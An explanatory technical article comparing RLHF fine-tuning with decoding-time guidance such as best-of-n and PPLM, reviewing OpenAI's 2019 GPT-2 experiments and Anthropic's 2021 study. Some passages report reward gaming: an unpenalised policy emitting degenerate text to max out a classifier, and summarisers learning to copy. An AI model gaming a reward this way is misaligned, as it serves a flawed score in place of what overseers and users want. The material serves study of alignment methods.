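# Fine-tuning a language model on a learned preference model, compared with using that model to guide decoding

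## What a preference model is and the two ways to use one

A preference model is a neural network trained to score an answer by how much people would like it. Many papers call it a reward model. To build one, developers show people several answers to the same request, record which one they pick, and train the network until the picked answers tend to score higher than the rest. It is useful because people can often recognise a helpful reply or a good summary, even though nobody can write down the rule that makes it good.

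A developer can use a preference model in two ways. One is to fine-tune a language model, which means training it further until its answers score well. The other is to leave the language model unchanged and use the scores while it produces an answer, either to pick the best of several finished attempts or to steer the text as it is generated. This is called decoding-time guidance. Fine-tuning is better known, mostly because of ChatGPT, and is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes it in three steps: train a language model that can follow requests, collect human comparisons and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against that reward model. Decoding-time guidance needs the same first two steps and differs only in the third.

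### Tokens, policies and the reference model

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then samples the next token, meaning it draws one at random according to those probabilities. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) gives an example in which the model starts with "The color of the sky", adds "is", and then adds "blue" to the longer text. Another run might draw a different token at either step and produce different text.

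The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If "is" had a probability of 0.9 and "blue" had a probability of 0.5 after it, the pair would have a probability of 0.45. A language model therefore implies a probability for every possible answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. Viewed as a distribution over answers, the language model is a *policy*, written $\pi(y \mid x)$. The *reference model*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is the policy before optimisation against the preference model. It is often a model already trained on example answers, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, notes.

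As a toy example, suppose someone asks why the sky is blue and the reference model can give only three answers. A wrong one (the sky reflects the sea) has probability 0.6, a vague one (it has to do with the air) has 0.3, and a good one (air scatters blue light more than red) has 0.1. A preference model gives them rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Without fine-tuning or guided decoding, the reference model has a mean reward of 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.50.

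### From pairwise choices to a score

Why ask people for choices, when the aim is a number? Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found in early experiments that people struggled to give consistent absolute scores, and that on synthetic tasks comparisons were almost as useful. The usual bridge from choices to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden strength and that the chance of one answer winning is its share of the two strengths. With each strength written as $e^r$, where $r$ is the score, this becomes

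$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In the toy case the vague answer should beat the wrong one 73% of the time (a gap of 1), and the good answer should beat the wrong one 88% of the time (a gap of 2).

Training runs this backwards. The choices are known and the scores are not, so the developer looks for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For one comparison in which a person chose $y^+$ over $y^-$, the loss to minimise is

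$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big).$$

If a labeller picks the vague answer over the wrong one, the loss is 0.31. If another labeller picks the wrong answer, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the two answers' scores closer together. Lambert describes the common network design as a language model with a small linear layer that turns its internal state at the last token into a single number.

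The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to all three changes nothing. A score of 2 therefore means little by itself and has to be compared with the scores of other answers to the same prompt. The score is an estimate of what people like, and anything built on it inherits its errors. Some errors come from using a single scale, which cannot represent a group that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Others come from noisy labels. When Ziegler and colleagues themselves chose the best of four texts, they agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, where random guessing would give 25%.

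### The target: reward minus a penalty for drifting

The obvious thing to do with a score is to maximise it. In the toy case that means giving the good answer every time, which sounds fine, but only because the toy has three answers and a trustworthy score. A real policy can produce endless strange texts that no labeller ever saw, and some of them will score high by mistake. The standard remedy is to charge the policy for moving away from the reference model:

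$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The first term is the expected reward. The second is the KL divergence, which measures in nats (units of the natural logarithm) how far the new distribution has moved from the old one. It is zero when the two are identical and grows as the policy gives more probability to answers that used to be rare. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* uses it to measure how much optimisation has taken place. The number $\beta$ sets how large a penalty is subtracted for each nat.

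Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the penalty. It preserves some variety in the answers, and it keeps the policy in the region where the preference model's scores are valid. In their style tasks it also helped define the task, because the labellers judged only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

This objective has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Put both terms under one sum:

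$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}.$$

The denominator looks almost like a probability distribution, except that it need not add up to 1. Call its sum $Z$ and divide by it:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

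The objective then becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first part does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. So the best policy is $\pi^*$, commonly called the *tilted distribution*, which is the reference distribution times the exponential of the reward over $\beta$, normalised. By the last equation, any policy falls short of the best possible value by exactly $\beta$ times its divergence from $\pi^*$, so maximising penalised reward is equivalent to moving towards the tilted distribution. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

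With $\beta = 1$, the three toy answers get weights of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, 0.3 × 2.718 = 0.815 and 0.1 × 7.389 = 0.739. Dividing each by their sum, 2.154, gives probabilities of about 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. Mean reward rises from 0.50 to about 1.06, with a KL divergence of about 0.30 nats. The wrong answer is still possible, but less than half as likely as before. Halving $\beta$ to 0.5 raises the good answer's probability to 0.66 and the KL divergence to 1.06 nats.

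*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the same exponential form to the Gibbs distribution of statistical physics and to control theory of the 2000s, and describes the language-model literature as largely having rediscovered it. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the objective is also the same when the reward comes from an automatic check of whether an answer is correct, instead of from people.

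### Two ways to get there

We can't use the formula for $\pi^*$ directly because we can't compute $Z$. It is a sum over every answer the model could write, and the model has tens of thousands of tokens to choose from at each step. Both uses of a preference model avoid computing this sum.

Fine-tuning changes the policy's weights until its distribution comes close to $\pi^*$. The language model writes an answer, the preference model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm (in most early work Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO) adjusts the weights so that answers with high penalised reward become more probable. This repeats over many prompts. The preference model usually gives its score only at the end of the answer, while the penalty is applied at each token. After training, answering a query takes only one ordinary sample from the new policy, without the preference model.

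The fine-tuned policy only approximates the optimum, and the quality of the approximation depends on how well the training went. Ziegler and colleagues could measure the gap in one experiment because they used a known reward function, a classifier of positive and negative reviews. They estimated the optimum by sampling many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them by $e^{r/\beta}$. After two million training continuations, PPO still fell clearly short of the optimum, but longer training closed most of the gap. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* notes that PPO and its successors also tend to optimise surrogates for the objective.

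Fine-tuning also involves a less obvious approximation. The formula for $\pi^*$ holds separately for each prompt, but training uses an average over a collection of prompts, and the policy must then generalize to new ones. Guidance avoids this step because it is applied to each prompt separately, though the preference model must still score responses to unfamiliar prompts sensibly.

Decoding-time guidance leaves $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ unchanged and applies the tilt during decoding. The simplest method samples several complete answers and chooses among them by score. Token-level guidance changes the probability of each next token, often using a value function, which predicts the finished answer's reward from an unfinished one. Some decoding methods start explicitly from the fine-tuning objective. *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (2025), for instance, starts from the same penalised reward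 and optimum, then uses that optimum at decoding time to choose an answer that agrees well with the other likely ones.

Fine-tuning takes extra compute once, during training, while guidance takes it at every query. Suppose training takes as much compute as generating 10 million answers, and guidance samples 16 answers per query and keeps one. Guidance then generates 15 extra answers per query, so its extra compute matches that of training after roughly 670,000 queries, or sooner if scoring the answers takes a lot of compute. Below that number guidance takes less compute overall, but a service with millions of users soon passes it.

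### Best-of-n and its KL formula

The simplest form of guidance is best-of-$n$, which samples $n$ answers from the reference model, scores each one, and returns the highest-scoring one. Many papers call it rejection sampling. It doesn't need access to the language model's weights or token probabilities.

In the toy case with $n = 2$, best-of-n returns the wrong answer only if both draws are wrong, which happens with probability 0.6² = 0.36. Both draws are wrong or vague with probability 0.9² = 0.81, so it returns the vague answer with probability 0.81 − 0.36 = 0.45 and the good answer with the remaining probability, 0.19. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove more generally that when answers have distinct rewards, best-of-n returns $y$ with probability $F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n$, where $F(y)$ is the probability that a single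 draw scores no higher than $y$ and $F^-(y)$ is the probability that it scores strictly lower.

| Policy | Wrong | Vague | Good | Mean reward | KL (nats) | Reward minus KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Tilted distribution, β = 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| Best-of-2 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.83 | 0.12 | 0.71 |

Best-of-2 gains less reward than the tilted distribution but also moves less from the original model, so the two rows are not directly comparable. A tilted distribution that moves the same 0.12 nats ($\beta$ of about 1.5) gets a reward of 0.85, barely more than the 0.83 of best-of-2. Beirami and colleagues found a similarly small gap in a three-answer example of their own, although the distributions themselves looked quite different.

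However close the rewards come, best-of-n uses only the ranking of the answers, whereas the tilted distribution uses the size of the gaps between their scores. If the good answer scored 20 instead of 2, best-of-2 would still return it 19% of the time, while the tilted distribution would return almost nothing else. A softer variant of best-of-n takes the gaps into account by drawing $n$ answers and picking one at random with weights $e^{r/\beta}$. Jiao, Chen and Li (2025), in *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance*, prove that, for bounded rewards, the output of this procedure converges to the tilted distribution as $n$ grows. The two can still differ substantially when $n$ is small. With two draws and $\beta = 1$, the soft variant returns the toy answers with probabilities 0.47, 0.37 and 0.16, compared with 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34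 under the tilted distribution.

Papers that compare best-of-n with fine-tuning usually plot reward against KL, and for best-of-n they take the KL from a formula:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For $n = 2$ this is 0.19 nats. The true value in the toy case is 0.12, and the two differ because sampled answers can repeat. If we line up all possible answers by reward along the interval from 0 to 1, giving each a stretch as long as its probability, then sampling an answer amounts to drawing a uniform random point. Best-of-n keeps the rightmost of $n$ points, which has density $nv^{n-1}$ at position $v$. The divergence of that density from the uniform one is exactly $\log n - (n-1)/n$.

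But this counts every position as a separate outcome. In the toy case, the wrong answer fills the whole stretch from 0 to 0.6, so a winning point at 0.1 produces the same text as one at 0.5. Merging positions into answers averages out the differences within each stretch, which cannot increase the divergence, so the formula is an upper bound. Beirami and colleagues proved this after several papers had used the formula as an equality, and Mroueh (2024) derived the same bound differently in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*.

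The bound is looser when answers repeat more often. If no single answer has a probability above $\delta$, the error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, which is negligible for long free-form answers and moderate $n$. When Beirami and colleagues tried the formula on Gemma 9B, an open Google model, it was already loose at around 20 samples for a prompt like "What is the capital of France?" In the toy case, the true KL cannot exceed log 10, or 2.30 nats, its value when the good answer is given every time. The formula exceeds that limit at $n = 27$ and keeps increasing with $n$. Because the formula overestimates the KL, curves drawn with it overstate how far best-of-n has moved and make it look somewhat worse than it is.

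The formula also shows that fine-tuning can move a policy further from the reference model than is practical with best-of-n. Under best-of-n, KL grows only with the logarithm of $n$, so each further nat requires nearly three times as many samples. Ziegler and colleagues let their fine-tuned policies move 6 nats from the reference model in one style task and 10 in another. To move as far, best-of-n would need at least 1,100 samples per query for the first and about 60,000 for the second. It may not have to move as far to earn the same reward, since a nat may not yield the same gain under both methods.

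### What a fair comparison holds equal

The two methods can be compared because they share a target, but the comparison is easy to do badly. A fair comparison gives both methods the same base model, preference model, total compute and tuning effort, and evaluates them with the same judge, which is independent of both.

Comparing the two methods requires using the same base model for both. If fine-tuning starts from a stronger model than the one that guidance steers, the result mostly reflects that difference. The preference model must also be the same, because models trained on different preference data define different targets, and the method that uses the better preference model will tend to win regardless of its own merits.

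Compute is harder to equalise, because one method uses it in training and the other at each query. A comparison has to count both and state how many queries the training compute is spread over. Holding KL fixed instead of compute can even reverse a ranking. Beirami and colleagues compared best-of-n with a procedure that keeps sampling until an answer passes a reward threshold. Best-of-n gave more reward for a given KL, but the threshold procedure gave more reward for a given amount of compute.

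The judge must be independent of the preference model because both methods favour answers that the model overrates, and they may do so to different degrees. Suppose that in the toy case the third answer is a fluent falsehood that the preference model overrates, so the true values are 0, 1 and 0. The tilted distribution still beats best-of-2 on the preference model's scores, by 1.06 to 0.83, but loses on true value, by 0.38 to 0.45. With $\beta$ at 0.5, its true value drops to 0.27, below the reference model's 0.30, which is an example of overoptimisation. To measure this effect, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of human labellers. They trained a second, proxy preference model on its labels, optimised against the proxy, and used the gold model's scores to evaluate the results. Human judges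 may not be independent either. Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to evaluate a policy with the same pool of labellers that trained it, since the policy may have learned the labellers' quirks.

Tuning effort gets the least attention of the five. Best-of-n has a single setting, $n$, and is hard to get wrong. PPO has a learning rate, a batch size, a number of passes over each batch, a penalty $\beta$ and a stopping point. Its results also depend on chance. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference model. A weak PPO result may therefore reflect a hurried search through these settings. Token-level guidance also has settings to tune, such as how strongly to push each token. If a researcher tunes them carefully but compares against an off-the-shelf PPO baseline, the measured difference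 is partly due to unequal tuning.

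## 2019: OpenAI fine-tunes GPT-2 on a model of human preferences

In September 2019, Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI used a learned preference model to fine-tune GPT-2, a large pretrained language model that OpenAI had announced that February. Earlier work on learning from human preferences had mostly used simple simulated settings such as Atari games. Other researchers had applied reinforcement learning to text, but usually with a reward computed by a formula, such as ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. Ziegler and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 for four tasks. In two of them, it had to continue a passage of fiction, either in a positive, happy mood or with vivid physical description. In the other two, it had to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset or news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail.

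### From choices among four samples to a trained policy

The main experiments used a GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. For the style tasks, the researchers first trained it further on books from BookCorpus, so the reference model already wrote fiction. The model was given excerpts of 32 to 64 tokens and continued each one for 24 tokens.

Labellers working through Scale AI, a data-labelling company, read each excerpt with four continuations and picked the best. Offering four instead of two gets more out of the time a person spends reading the excerpt. If the labeller picks continuation $b$, the loss is

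$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3} e^{r(x,y_i)}}.$$

With only two continuations, this is the Bradley-Terry loss again.

The researchers built the preference model on a second copy of the language model and trained it for only one pass through the labels, to avoid overfitting the small dataset. They rescaled its scores to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the reference model's own samples. They also tried to save computation by using a single network for the policy and the preference model, but this failed. The policy trained on 2 million samples and the preference model on at most 60,000, so the shared network could not keep performing both tasks well without overfitting the labels.

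OpenAI then trained the policy with PPO for 2 million episodes, each made up of one continuation and its penalised reward. A continuation with no full stop between its 16th and 24th tokens received a fixed score of −1, one standard deviation below the reference model's average.

Since a fixed $\beta$ did not guarantee a fixed distance from the reference model, the researchers set a target distance for the style tasks and let $\beta$ vary:

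$$e_t = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\, e_t).$$

The formula raises $\beta$ when the policy's KL divergence is above the target and lowers it when the divergence is below. If the target is 10 nats and the divergence is 11, the error $e_t$ is 0.1 and $\beta$ rises by 1%. If the divergence is 15, the formula clips the error from 0.5 to 0.2 and $\beta$ rises by 2%, the most it can change in one step. Doubling $\beta$ therefore takes at least 35 steps. For the summaries, the researchers kept $\beta$ constant, at 0.03 for TL;DR and 0.1 for the news articles.

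They also showed that, without the penalty, a policy that maximised a sentiment classifier's score produced the same string for different excerpts, "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier gave such text a 99.97% probability of being positive.

Even with the penalty, PPO moves the policy towards text unlike the samples that trained the preference model. Ziegler and colleagues therefore compared two ways of collecting labels. In the offline version, labellers judged only samples from the reference model. In the online version, they kept judging fresh samples from the current policy, and the researchers retrained the preference model 19 times during the run, each time starting from the original language model. Three quarters of the labels due after the initial batch had to be collected by the halfway point. Best-of-n has less need for fresh labels because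 all its candidates come from the reference model, although by design it selects the extreme cases among them.

### Style tasks: 5,000 labels were enough

For each of 1,024 excerpts in the final evaluation, three labellers each picked the best of four continuations, two from each of the two models being compared. The policy trained with 5,000 offline labels beat the untuned model on 88% of excerpts for sentiment and 86% for descriptiveness. More labels did not help, as this policy nearly tied with one trained with 20,000, winning 48% and 47% of the time. Online labelling made no clear difference either.

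The researchers also trained a policy on the scores of a classifier that distinguished positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. Judges preferred the policy trained on human choices to the classifier-trained policy 77% to 23% on sentiment. A learned preference model was therefore useful even though an automatic score for roughly the same quality already existed. One limitation is that the judges came from the same pool as the labellers who had supplied the training choices.

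The printed samples give some idea of what the policy learned. In one excerpt, three visitors walk up to a police constable, and somebody smiles at them in all three of the tuned model's continuations. Somebody also smiles in all three of its continuations of a tense scene about two characters, Gunnar and Ailia. The untuned model's continuations of both passages contain no smiles.

Ziegler and colleagues left out error bars because they had no estimate of the largest source of variation, the randomness between training runs. Repeating a run with human labels was expensive. A later open-source project, *lm human preference details*, reran both style tasks with ten random seeds each, using the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters).

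### Summaries: the policy learned to copy

Summarisation took far more labels. The main policy used 60,000, which the researchers collected online. They compared it with several other methods, including a supervised baseline, GPT-2 trained on the human-written summaries in each dataset, and a trivial method called lead-3, which copies the first three sentences of the text. The table gives the share of articles on which labellers preferred the 60,000-label policy.

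| Compared with | TL;DR | CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned GPT-2 | 96% | 91% |
| Supervised baseline | 97% | 80% |
| Supervised baseline, then preference tuning | 80% | 74% |
| Human-written reference summaries | 96% | 84% |
| Lead-3 | 45% | 40% |
| Same method, 60,000 offline labels | 64% | 65% |
| Same method, 30,000 online labels | 40% | 62% |

The policy beat the human-written summaries on 96% of Reddit posts, but this is less remarkable because it also lost to lead-3. Both results are explained by copying, as the policy copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on TL;DR and 98% of the time on CNN/Daily Mail. Ziegler and colleagues called their models "smart copiers" because the models varied which sentences they copied. On CNN/Daily Mail, the summary opened with the article's first three words 78% of the time, but only 1.4% of the time when the article began with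 an uninformative preamble. The ability to skip preambles may not have come from the preference model, because the untuned GPT-2 also skipped them.

Copying did make the summaries mostly accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries per dataset for statements that the source did not support. The policy trained on 60,000 labels produced accurate summaries for 26 of the Reddit posts and 29 of the news articles, compared with 8 and 19 for the supervised baseline. The baseline paraphrased badly, often swapping names or running sentences together. In their instructions, the researchers told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying. Some of the untuned model's samples copied the source and were accurate, so training reinforced copying.

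This cannot be the whole explanation, because the human-written summaries lost too. In OpenAI's blog post about the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the researchers wrote that they disagreed with their labellers here and found the reference summaries accurate and better at capturing the overall message. They suspected that the labellers were taking a shortcut. Copied sentences are easy to spot, but checking a paraphrase requires reading the source closely, so a labeller in a hurry can follow the rule "if the summary copies, then select it." The online setup made this harder to catch because labels had to come back within about 30 minutes, which left little time for quality control.

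Figures on agreement are weak evidence for the same conclusion. According to the paper's appendix, two labellers picked the same TL;DR summary 46% of the time, while a labeller and one of the researchers did so only 38% of the time. The labellers could have shared a habit that the researchers did not. But the margins of error nearly overlap, and the main text gives the agreement between researchers and labellers as 46% rather than 38%.

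The preference model and PPO had therefore both worked roughly as intended, and the problem was what the labels rewarded. Best-of-n with the same preference model would probably also have favoured copied sentences. But it is a weaker optimiser and might have copied less, because it could only have chosen among summaries that the untuned GPT-2 already wrote, and fewer than one in ten of that model's sentences were copies. Ziegler and colleagues did not run this comparison, and none of the competitors in their human evaluations used the preference model at decoding time.

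Ranking the policies by ROUGE produced a very different order from the labellers' preferences. On average ROUGE, the 60,000-label policy scored below the supervised baseline on both datasets, and the policy with supervised training followed by preference tuning scored highest. This combined policy also copied much less than the 60,000-label policy, copying whole sentences 6% of the time on TL;DR and 30% on CNN/Daily Mail. Labellers still preferred the 60,000-label policy to it, by 80% to 20% on TL;DR and 74% to 26% on CNN/Daily Mail.

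The evidence for online labelling is not strong. It consists of the 64% and 65% in the table (the paper's introduction gives 71% for TL;DR) and a ROUGE gain of about 3 points for the news articles. On TL;DR, the 60,000-label policy lost 60% to 40% to one with half as many labels, which suggests that chance differences between runs can be about as large as the apparent benefit of online labelling. The researchers acknowledged that the ROUGE gain might be largely noise.

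Online labelling was also hard to run. Data collection, preference-model training and PPO all depended on one another, so a bug in any of them could ruin the whole run. One bug, introduced during a code reorganisation, flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. Flipping the reward alone would normally produce gibberish, but with both flipped, training pushed the policy towards the lowest-rated text while keeping its English natural. Labellers had instructions to rate sexually explicit continuations very low, and the policy soon wrote nothing else, even when the excerpt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. For later work, they planned to collect labels in large batches between training runs.

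### How close PPO came to the exact optimum

The most useful result for comparing training with decoding comes from a smaller experiment that used the Amazon-review classifier as the reward and the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 as the policy. Because the researchers knew this reward exactly, they could separate two sources of loss that are usually mixed together.

To test how much the preference model's error affected fine-tuning, OpenAI simulated a labeller who always picked the continuation with the highest classifier score. It trained a preference model on those choices, then used PPO to fine-tune GPT-2 against that model. With 20,000 to 60,000 simulated choices, the resulting policy reached nearly the same classifier score as one trained directly on the classifier's scores.

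The other loss comes from PPO itself. The best possible policy for a given $\beta$ is the tilted distribution, and its mean reward can be estimated without any training. Draw $N$ continuations $y_1, \dots, y_N$ of the same excerpt from the reference model, score each one, and take a weighted average:

$$\hat{R}(\beta) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} r(x,y_i)\, e^{r(x,y_i)/\beta}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{r(x,y_i)/\beta}}.$$

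The weights correct for drawing the samples from the reference model instead of the tilted distribution. Repeating this for different values of $\beta$ traces a curve of the highest reward achievable at each KL. PPO was below this curve after the usual 2 million episodes, but longer training mostly closed the gap.

The curve stops where the estimate would need too many samples, because reweighting cannot recover an answer that never turned up in the sample. In the toy example about the blue sky, ten draws from the reference model miss the good answer 35% of the time, and the estimate then leaves it out. Because KL is an average log-ratio, a typical answer from the tilted distribution is about $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$ times less likely under the reference model. Finding answers like it takes around 20 draws per excerpt at 3 nats, 400 at 6 nats and 22,000 at 10 nats. PPO kept earning higher rewards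 at distances where the researchers could not practically draw enough samples to estimate the optimum.

Ziegler and colleagues used the curve only to evaluate PPO, but it also shows the reward that the soft variant of best-of-n would approach with enough samples. The plot is therefore in effect an early comparison between training and very thorough sampling, with the same base model and the same reward. Where sampling was feasible, it achieved higher reward than PPO at the usual training length. Further along the curve, only PPO had results, and it needed just one sample per query, which was an early reason to prefer training.

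The value of the outer region is less certain. The reward there was a review classifier, and the researchers noted that higher scores came with less natural text. Still, the sentiment policy that won 88% of its human comparisons had a target of 10 nats, so people can like the results at distances that sampling would need tens of thousands of draws to reach. The experiment leaves open whether they would have liked the best of 16 samples nearly as much.

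### Steering GPT-2 as it writes

In December 2019, a group mostly at Uber AI proposed a way to control GPT-2 without training it. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, combined the language model $p(x)$ with a small attribute model $p(a \mid x)$, which estimates the probability that a text $x$ has some attribute $a$, such as positive sentiment. The aim was to sample from

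$$p(x \mid a) \propto p(x)\, p(a \mid x).$$

This is the tilted distribution again, with $\log p(a \mid x)$ as the reward and $\beta = 1$, but the score comes from an attribute model that was not trained on comparisons between answers. For sentiment, the attribute model was a single-layer classifier trained on labelled sentences from film reviews. For topics, it was only a list of words.

The method, PPLM for short, leaves GPT-2's weights unchanged and alters the internal vectors that the model stores for each earlier token and uses to predict the next one. At every step, PPLM runs the model forward and applies the classifier to the result. It then works backwards to find the small change in the stored vectors that would raise the classifier's probability, and applies that change. After 3 to 10 rounds of this, GPT-2 computes a new distribution for the next token from the altered vectors and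 samples from it.

Like PPO, PPLM needs safeguards to keep its output close to ordinary language. It includes a KL term in the gradient and blends the altered next-token distribution with the original one. The size of the changes also matters. Dathathri and colleagues steered the opening "The potato" towards science at increasing strengths. Moderate settings produced passages about research on potatoes, while the strongest repeated the word "experiment" over and over, much like the gibberish PPO produces without its penalty.

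PPLM also differs from PPO in that its sentiment version accounts only for the effect of its changes on the next token, to keep the computation manageable, while PPO trains on the score of the whole continuation. Dathathri and colleagues partly made up for this by generating ten passages, dropping repetitive ones, and keeping the one that the classifier scored highest. Their full method is therefore token-level guidance followed by best-of-10. They also tested the parts separately, with human judges deciding whether each passage had the intended sentiment or topic.

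| Method | Right sentiment | Right topic |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-2 | 19.3% | 11.1% |
| Ranking several samples | 41.5% | 15.8% |
| Steering | 39.6% | 46.9% |
| Steering, then ranking | 73.7% | 51.7% |

Ranking alone controlled sentiment as well as steering alone, and judges rated its passages more fluent, at 3.65 out of 5 compared with 2.79 for steering. But ranking had little effect on topic. Dathathri and colleagues attributed this difference to how often the untuned model produces the right kind of text by chance. GPT-2 writes a gloomy sentence fairly often but rarely brings up a given topic unprompted, and ranking can only select from what the model generates. The researchers also tried a simpler form of token-level guidance, reweighting the next-token probabilities directly by the classifier's score, but it barely changed the sentiment.

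### The first comparison with a preference-tuned model

Dathathri and colleagues also compared PPLM with the GPT-2 that OpenAI had fine-tuned for positive sentiment. They used each to continue 15 short openings, such as "The chicken" and "The lake", three times, which gave 45 pairs of texts. Nine outside annotators judged the pairs, three to a pair, without knowing which method had produced which text. For each pair, they chose the more positive text or answered "both" or "neither".

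PPLM's passages counted as positive 84.4% of the time, compared with 13.3% (6 of 45 passages) for the tuned model's. A more detailed table in the same paper gives the tuned model 26.7% (12 passages), still far below PPLM's figure. The tuned model's text was also strange. Its perplexity, which measures how poorly another language model predicts a text, was 217, compared with 47 for PPLM's.

An automatic sentiment classifier found the two models much closer. It rated 77.8% of the tuned model's passages positive, while PPLM hit its intended sentiment 78.8% of the time, averaged over positive and negative targets. The classifier scored each passage by itself, whereas the annotators compared it with a rival model's passage, and their results depended on the rival. PPLM's share was 61% against one baseline and 84% against OpenAI's model. The tuned model may well have written mildly positive text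 that seemed neutral beside PPLM's.

The comparison was far from fair. PPLM steered a GPT-2 with 345 million parameters. A table in the paper lists OpenAI's tuned model at the same size, but OpenAI had released tuned versions only of the 124-million-parameter model. The two methods also used different scoring models, a film-review classifier for PPLM and a model of which story continuations people found happiest for OpenAI. Dathathri and colleagues chose PPLM's settings for this task but ran OpenAI's model as released. That model had been trained to add 24 tokens to a sizeable excerpt of fiction, and here it had to write from two or three words about a potato, which may explain much of its strange text.

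No one equalised compute between the two methods either. PPLM took ten gradient steps per token and generated ten passages for each one it returned, so it did about 100 gradient computations per returned token. OpenAI's training run did roughly 190 million in total, counting four passes over 2 million continuations of 24 tokens. PPLM would reach that total after returning about 40,000 passages of 50 tokens, though this crude count ignores model size and the cost of labels.

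The comparison met only one of the five conditions for a fair test, an independent judge, since the annotators had no part in training either model. We therefore can't tell from the result whether steering or fine-tuning makes better use of a preference model. It does show that a small team could get strong control over sentiment from a tiny classifier and a public language model. PPLM was also more flexible, because it could generate negative text after a change of target. OpenAI's model would have needed another training run to do that, so it was included only in the positive half of the test.

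That flexibility required a lot of extra computation at every query. *Plug-and-Play Conversational Models* (2020) applied this kind of steering to dialogue and found that it worked, but that the extra computation made the system unsuitable for interactive use. It therefore removed that computation from decoding, still without fine-tuning the large language model.

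## 2021: Anthropic's study of preference models

In December 2021, Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, an AI company founded that year, published a long study titled *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They tested several simple ways of bringing a language model closer to a helpful, honest and harmless general assistant. They trained many preference models but never trained a policy against one, although readers easily mistake the paper for Anthropic's first use of RLHF. They wrote that preference models could serve as filters or, "more powerfully", as rewards for reinforcement learning. Anthropic's policies trained with such rewards came four months later, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022).

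The 2021 paper contains three main studies: one examines prompting, one compares preference models with imitation, and one examines an inexpensive way to pre-train preference models. All three used language models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The largest was 67 times the size of the GPT-2 model in OpenAI's main 2019 experiments.

### Prompting, and training a prompt into the weights

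The simplest method used no preference model. Two of the researchers wrote 14 imaginary conversations between a person and a polite, accurate assistant, about 4,600 words in all, and placed them before the user's input. Language models tend to continue in the style of the text that came before, so the model answered roughly as the imaginary assistant would.

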